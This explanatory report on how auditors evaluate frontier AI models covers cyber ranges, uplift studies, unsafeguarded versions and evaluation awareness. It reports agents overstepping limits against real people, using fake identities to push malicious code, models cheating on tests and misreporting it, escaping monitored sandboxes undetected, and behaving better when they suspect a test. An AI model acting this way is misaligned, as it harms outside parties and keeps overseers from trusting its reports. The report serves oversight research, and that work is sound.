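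Human uplift studies measure more directly how much a model would help someone do something dangerous. Researchers give people a harmless task that requires similar skills, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. Both groups should have internet access, because the question is how much the model adds to what people can already find online.

These studies need many participants. Suppose 12 of 30 beginners succeed with Tern's help and 6 of 30 without it, a difference of 20 percentage points. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30), or about 23 points, so Tern may have made no difference. To reduce the margin to 10 points, the researchers would need about 154 people in each group. Tern's auditors have 12 days for this topic, so they would have to rely on written tests and state that they did not measure practical success.

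A model can also add to the danger indirectly. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialized biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, limiting access to the original tools offers less protection, and a set of biology questions would not reveal this ability.

### Cyberattacks and the Zero Energy result

Cyberattacks are easier to simulate because a test network can run much of the same software as a real one. Evaluators first used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely included anyone watching for an intruder. UK AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to link many steps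 into one attack.

Tests of single skills still help show where a model is weak. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws, but 52% on evading detection, about the same as OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets (those with strong defenses).

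AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. It represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models could reach the network but had no account on it, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. They received no further guidance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the successes at 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and all 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models devised experiments and built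 or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of the important caveats to this result. One is a setup error that let the models reach protected internal systems without first getting through the outer part of the network. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have gotten through the outer part. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models.

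The absence of defenders may matter more. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. In a real company, security staff would have many hours to notice an intruder working at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace. Evasion was also GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's tests. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But AISI notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the model's results.

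Even with these caveats, the result is a strong lower bound on capability, and AISI says it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. It also shows that a negative finding can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Irregular had reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but AISI later saw the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings may be correct, because the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no standard definition.

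AISI spent five months building and securing the Zero Energy range. The range is already saturated, although AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to last much longer. Evaluators can still use it to compare models' speed and cost.

### Automated AI research and time horizons

Evaluators test whether a model can do AI research because a developer might use it to build stronger models faster than anyone can make them safe. They can give the model a research or programming task, such as speeding up a training program, and compare its result with an expert's. But they can't quickly score many research decisions, such as which idea to pursue for the next six months.

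For its Frontier Risk Report, METR combined six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges with information from the companies about how they used AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgment. An auditor who used only automatically scored tasks would have missed this weakness. According to its website, METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic as of October 2026.

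METR also summarizes a model's ability on software tasks as a time horizon. It first finds or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If Tern had a horizon of eight hours and k were 1, it would succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, and Tern might finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

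AISI calculates similar figures for cyberattacks but calls them inexact predictors, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. Estimates also become less reliable when a model can do nearly everything in the test, because the result then depends on a few very long tasks.

That happened when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, with the added problem that the model often cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

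| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimated time horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and discarding it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the resulting figures a robust measurement.

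METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This evidence is reasonable but weaker, because the scores came from the developer and a new model could depart from the trend. OpenAI also had to review and approve the report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

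### What ten failures show

Suppose Tern fails at a range ten times in a row. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, auditors can look for the p that would produce ten failures only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So Tern could have a true success rate of about 26% and the auditors might still have seen no successes. With 30 failures, this upper limit falls to about 10%, and with 100, to about 3%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run. Failed runs may cost more than successful ones because the model keeps trying until its budget runs out. AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves computing power by ending repeats once an estimate is precise or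 stable enough.

By the same calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be alarming.

The 26% limit covers only bad luck with one test setup. If the auditors gave Tern poor tools, the success rate with good ones could be much higher, and extra runs with the same tools wouldn't reveal it. Partial progress can help here. AISI records how many of the 32 steps each model completes on The Last Ones, and a model that regularly reaches step 30 is more worrying than one that stops at step 3, although both have failed. Tern's auditors might write:

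Tern did not complete the range in any of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. This result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Its best run reached step 19 of 32, and its results were still improving when the budget ran out, so a better-equipped attacker might get further.

### Keeping the tests away from real people

Testing for dangerous abilities can cause harm, so evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agents can reach. But attackers can use the internet, so testing an agent without it may underestimate what the agent could do for an attacker. AISI therefore gave agents open internet access in a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

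The comparison covered seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

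AISI had deliberately left the internet open, so the agents had not broken out of the sandbox. No one had told them to deceive people. They were trying to solve the challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made this seem impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt only partly explains the behavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then stopped the runs within an hour.

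The incident also made some of the test runs dependent on each other. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. An auditor therefore could not safely include those runs in the calculation for repeated failures or successes.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. It then resumed most of its testing. Evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test, whereas these cyber tests used to have it by default.

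Other evaluators face the same trade-off between realism and containment. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Tern's auditors could download the tools Tern needs in advance, keep the range off the internet, and have a person solve the challenge before Tern attempts it to check that the intended route works. If they think internet access would have made Tern more capable, they should report that as a limitation.

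## Testing versions of the model without safeguards

A model that refuses to answer a test's questions can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked the model detailed questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model refused them all and scored zero, compared with about 20% for human experts. OpenAI then trained a copy to answer such questions and to be better at biology, and the copy scored higher than the experts. An auditor who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model knew nothing dangerous.

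Leaving refusals out of the score still doesn't measure what the model can do. Suppose Tern's auditors ask it 100 dangerous questions, and it refuses 70 and gets 24 of the other 30 right. Its score is 24% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the auditors leave them out. If Tern had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 24% to 94%. The 30 questions it answered were probably the least alarming, so its accuracy on them is a poor estimate of its accuracy on the rest.

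Refusals limited what SecureBio could learn when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters, but the model still had the refusal behavior it learned in post-training. On most of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, it refused so often that the remaining answers supported few conclusions. Three biologists also questioned the model for about 22 hours in total, but two of them couldn't tell how much it knew about their own specialties because it refused too often.

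In some refusals, the model said it couldn't assist and suggested a safer alternative, but still included correct answers to the original task. On one task, every run included a refusal, yet the model scored above zero. Auditors therefore have to read what follows a refusal, as an attacker would.

### Three versions that answer different questions

SecureBio asks developers for versions as close as possible to the released product, and also for versions without filters or safety training. Auditors can learn different things from each kind of unsafeguarded version:

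| Version | Remaining protection | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Released model with its filters off | Refusals learned in post-training | How well does the model resist harmful requests if a filter fails or a product doesn't have one? |
| Helpful-only model, trained not to refuse | None | What could the model do for someone who got past every safeguard? |
| Model trained further to simulate a malicious owner | None, and it has practiced skills an attacker would want | What could a skilled attacker who had the weights turn it into? |

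The first two versions can give opposite results on the same task. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the version OpenAI planned to launch, with its filters off, and a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint, which OpenAI calls "railfree." One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The launch version refused outright. The helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded, beating a commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts. (It used a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient for a real attacker.)

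The model's refusals should reassure a company that builds on it without OpenAI's filters, but the high score shows the potential harm if those refusals fail.

### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI needed the third kind of version for gpt-oss because it planned to publish the weights, which would let anyone train the model further. Until then, developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a determined attacker would modify that version.

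OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made one version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They did not release any of these versions.

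OpenAI's researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, then one of the company's strongest models, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High," its threshold for a model that could, for example, give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. The comparison with the open-weight models was meant to show how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

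In biology, the retrained model's results depended on the kind of question:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on making a biological weapon | Lower | About equal | Higher |
| Obscure practical knowledge | About equal | About equal to the best | Above most individuals, below their consensus |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly higher | Lower |
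| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Higher | Below a strong expert |

The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. The retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so refusals weren't hiding any ability that the anti-refusal training could reveal. It usually failed because of problems such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

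Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the rivals. This made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, which strengthens their conclusion that releasing it would add little to what attackers could already do. But they also list reasons why they may have underestimated gpt-oss itself, including small training sets and simple tools.

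Outside review of the method was important because OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang read an early draft and non-public details of the training, and had an hour to question the study's authors. They made 22 recommendations and labeled 12 highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones. For instance, it added training data on finding errors in lab procedures and a new test of that skill with questions that had never been online.

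OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several tries at each step in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected it to add little. Another was to stop using the test on published lab procedures when judging whether the model had reached High, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping the test would leave a major gap. The third concerned how to count refusals by closed models. Publishing the rejected advice lets readers judge OpenAI's reasons, though an hour of questions is much less thorough than an audit. In its own tests, SecureBio also found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable than o3.

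OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High in biology or hacking, and OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025. The second conclusion, that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, depended partly on timing, because the same results would have looked more like an advance a few weeks earlier. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and their scores were close enough to the retrained model's to support the conclusion.

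### How later models have changed the comparison

An auditor could not make the same argument using today's leading closed models instead of o3. The argument worked because o3 was below the High threshold, so a model no more capable than o3 was presumably below it too. OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, a level above High. A new open-weight model could be much less capable than GPT-6 Astra and still be very dangerous, so auditors have to compare it with the threshold directly or find a reference model that is below the threshold.

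Human experts have also become a less useful benchmark. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than experts at finding errors in lab procedures, which was part of the reassurance about it. But in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. It got 68% on the test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio reports the same pattern across nine companies' models, with the leading ones now above its expert baselines, though these are only written tests.

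### Who has received unsafeguarded versions

OpenAI has the clearest public record of supplying versions without safeguards to private evaluators. It gave SecureBio the retrained gpt-oss in 2025, GPT-5.5 with filters off in April 2026, and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR also received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree version.

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests included Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its misuse filters off, but a model without filters can still refuse requests. The US government's testing center also receives versions of models with reduced safeguards, but its general statement about them doesn't show which developers supplied them.

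Descriptions of evaluations often don't make clear which version the testers had. In its summary of the Frontier Risk Report, METR does not state whether any of the four companies' internal models lacked safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to a list of evaluations. The list marks the September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership with the developer but doesn't specify the version. The omission matters most for low scores, because readers need to know whether the model was able to refuse. SecureBio has committed to naming the configurations it had for every test it reports.

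### Combining results with and without safeguards

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass a model's safeguards and how the model performs when they do. Auditors can measure the first by attacking the complete product and the second by testing a helpful-only version.

Suppose helpful-only Tern completes a dangerous task on 40% of attempts, and the finished product's safeguards let 5% of such requests through. If the two are unrelated, an attacker succeeds on 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2%, of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

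1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. Without safeguards, 20 attempts at 40% each would make success almost certain. If the developer suspended the attacker's account after five attempts, the chance would fall to about 10%, at least until the attacker opened another account. The safeguards do reduce the risk, but an auditor who reported only the 2% would make them look much stronger than they are.

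Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter recognizes one version of a request, it will probably recognize similar ones. For repeated tries at hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues used a formula that allows for this:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(kᵅ)

where p is the success rate per attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α shows how much each new attempt adds. With α = 1, the attempts are independent and Tern's figure is 33%. With α = 0.5, 20 attempts are worth only about 4.5 independent ones and the figure drops to about 9%. Attackers who learn from each refusal could do better than 33%, however. Auditors can avoid guessing by measuring repeated attacks directly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of n attacks.

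The 5% and 40% rates may also be related. A request may get through because the attacker made it so vague that the answer is of little use. Multiplying the two rates would then overstate the danger. Auditors should check a sample of the answers that got through.

OpenAI combined both kinds of evidence when it decided to release GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), one of the hacking results behind the Critical rating comes from a version available through a program for cybersecurity defenders, not the default product. The company then argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. For example, the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure doesn't include the added protection from filters and monitoring. But the comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI acknowledges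 in the system card that it built such test prompts to defeat earlier models.

A high refusal rate shouldn't lower a model's capability rating, which is meant to show how good the safeguards need to be. A model can also easily reach a high refusal rate by refusing legitimate requests, so SecureBio's BioTIER test scores both failures to refuse high-risk prompts and failures to answer harmless ones. After its limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, whose refusal rates for high-risk prompts varied by more than 90 percentage points, so auditors can't assume that a developer's safeguards are typical.

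### Problems with a helpful-only version

Training a model to stop refusing may also damage its reasoning, in which case auditors will underestimate what the released model could do for an attacker. Wallace and colleagues found that they could bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This is encouraging, but it is one result from a developer using its own training system.

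To check whether the extra training made helpful-only Tern less capable, auditors can give both versions the same harmless questions. If released Tern gets 80% on the 500 factual questions and helpful-only Tern gets 70%, the auditors should treat the helpful-only version's results on weapons as probably too low. They also shouldn't use the helpful-only version to judge how honest or obedient the released model is, because the extra training may have changed those traits.

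A helpful-only version is also more dangerous if unauthorized people get access to it. If an evaluator's password leaks, the developer can close the account, but nobody can recall stolen weights. OpenAI encrypts GPT-6 Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can use them. Before the release, it also said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for riskier work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that testing dangerous abilities at the developer's offices could be more secure than remote access. Evaluators without the staff to travel would find this harder, and the developer could more easily watch what they test. For Tern, the auditors could use the helpful-only version through a monitored account that expires after the 24 days planned for cyber and weapons tests.

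### When the developer publishes the weights

For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters most. The developer's filters run on its own machines, so they don't protect copies running elsewhere, and anyone with a copy can train away the refusals. If Tern's developer published the weights, the relevant figure for the risk from a determined attacker would change from the 33% in the example to the helpful-only model's 40% per attempt, which further training might raise. Refusals would still stop casual misuse, and companies could add their own filters.

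Auditors should therefore ask for a malicious retraining test before the weights are released. For example, Moonshot's published hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro measures the model as released, after the company had removed security material from parts of its training. A test like OpenAI's would show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore and what that would cost.

Developers of open-weight models can argue, as OpenAI did, that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. This is a fair point about a single release, since withholding it wouldn't remove the other models. But if five releases in a row each score 4 points higher than the best open-weight model before them, together they raise the level by 20 points, and a developer that looks only at the increase could justify every one. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that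 developers also consider the absolute risk. An auditor should report both the absolute risk and the increase.

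## Testing how the model behaves and whether it recognizes a test

After measuring what Tern can do, its auditors must also find out what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Suppose they leave an administrator's password in a folder. In a capability test, they tell Tern to use the password to try to take over the administrator's account. In a behavior test, they ask it to repair some code, tell it to stay in its own folder, and see whether it uses the password when it gets stuck. Tern might succeed in 90% of the capability tests and misuse the password in 3% of the behavior tests, and the auditors couldn't work out either figure from the other.

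### How auditors observe behavior

In a scripted scenario, auditors fix the situation in advance and count how often the model does the wrong thing. The script may contain a temptation, like the password, or a task that nobody can complete honestly. Anthropic included impossible tasks in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Auditors can run the same script on every checkpoint and see whether the behavior has changed. But a script only covers misbehavior that somebody thought of, and it can't adapt to what the model does.

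Long simulated conversations are more flexible. One model plays the user and invents the results of any tools, the audited model responds, and another model reads the conversation and scores it. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works this way. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's in-house procedure, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 kinds of behavior. The model playing the user can also write the audited model's standing instructions, write replies for it, or go back to an earlier point and try something else. When auditing Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited group in April 2026, Anthropic also gave the model real software in a sandbox (*Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries).

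The scoring model makes mistakes, and these matter most when misbehavior is rare. Suppose Tern misbehaves in 23 of 2,300 sessions, and the scoring model catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the other sessions. It will flag about 21 real cases and 46 false ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. People therefore have to read the flagged sessions before anyone reports a rate.

Auditors can also compare the model's behavior with the developer's published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. They turn a rule into scenarios and check whether the model follows it. For example, the constitution says Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so auditors can run the same scenario with and without a sign that it is a test. These checks show whether training produced the behavior the developer wanted,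 but they don't assess whether the rules are good.

People also need to read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, because a score can't reveal a problem that nobody told the scoring model to look for. There are usually too many to read them all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the internet during cyber tests. The search found three incidents in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further cases as serious. Tern's auditors could have a model sort the transcripts, then read all the flagged ones and a random sample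 of the rest themselves.

Developers have some evidence that outsiders can't easily produce. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use, as well as running fixed tests and adversarial audits. Tern's auditors should ask for any such records, because their own tests cover only a few weeks.

### How often five models cheated

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examines cheating in the institute's capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, in which a model must find hidden text while following rules on how it may search. The study defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. Without being prompted to cheat, some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the machine they were running on or probed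 the test software for the answer.

AISI used another model to read each run's reasoning and actions and label any attempt to cheat. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases they had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model. The margins here assume that the runs were independent:

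| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | ±3.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | ±3.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | ±2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | ±2.6 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | ±2.4 points |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. If the 475 runs included repeats of the same tasks, the true margins of error would be wider. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

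When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of these denials may have been honest misunderstandings, since models that acknowledged an action often said the rules allowed it. Auditors therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

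Reading the chain of thought helped only sometimes. The models often cheated without writing anything about it, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

The study covers only attempts to cheat, and only on hacking tasks, where a model already has instructions to break into something, so a 10% rate there doesn't mean that the same model would cheat on 10% of bookkeeping jobs. Because of these attempts, though, auditors have to check high capability scores for cheating. Cheating had already made METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unusable. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and knows of no successful cheating in them, though it can't rule out that it missed a case.

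### Claude Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox

A newer model from Anthropic did much better on a related test. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the company put it in a sandbox with deliberately weakened protections and checked whether it would use credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July incident.

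The UK institute also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as people intend, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, so they don't show how often the model suspected a test in Anthropic's sandbox. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and said this made real-world behavior harder to predict.

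AISI separately told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of all its runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网 reports. Mythos 5.2 therefore seems better at escaping than its predecessors, and Anthropic's low rate depends on the model seldom trying to escape.

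### Why recognizing a test weakens a good result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, auditors will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

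The possible error is large when a model nearly always suspects a test. Suppose Tern misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 scenarios, and its chain of thought mentions a possible test in 960 of them. If the suspicion makes no difference, Tern's rate of misbehavior is 3% with or without it. But if Tern behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all 30 failures come from the other 40 scenarios, and its rate when it doesn't suspect one is 30/40, or 75%. The auditors can narrow this range by counting the failures in scenarios where the chain of thought didn't mention a test, but some uncertainty remains because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

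Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. In an experiment, telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that thinks it is in a test of hacking skill might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

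peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a strong effect in the more familiar direction. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. In one scenario that tempted it to take a shortcut, it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, and the author calls it very tentative. It may still fit with the OpenAI result, because the added line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that there was one.

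Bad behavior remains informative even if the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the July incident. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a problem. If evaluators excused every failure in which the model mentioned a simulation, a model could pass by giving bad reasons for believing it was in one.

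### What auditors can do about it

Auditors can make scenarios more realistic by using real software, plausible file names and tasks of realistic length. OpenAI built tests from incidents involving a long-running model, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in actual use. This is better evidence that the tests reflect real use than their designers' impression that they look realistic. But small clues are hard to remove. In a 2026 experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a partial timeline of the institute's research. A more capable model would probably find clues that the auditors don't know they left.

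Testing a model on real conversations avoids some of these clues, because the conversations were never designed as tests. Before release, a developer can take conversations that users had with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and check it for misbehavior. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and reports that the realistic context seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. The method is weaker for very rare misbehavior, which may not appear in the sample, and for kinds of use that no earlier user tried. It is also harder to apply to agents, because an old record doesn't contain the files and websites that a new model might open.

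Outside auditors rarely have access to the conversations, because they are private. OpenAI has tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that it was still informative about misbehavior in real use. Tern's auditors could do the same. They could also ask the developer to run their checks on its private data and return only the totals, though they would then have to trust the developer to run the checks as agreed.

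With white-box access, auditors can look for test awareness that the model doesn't put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its simulated conversations. In 43% of transcripts, the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because awareness that makes a model more careful calls for the opposite correction to awareness that makes it more reckless.

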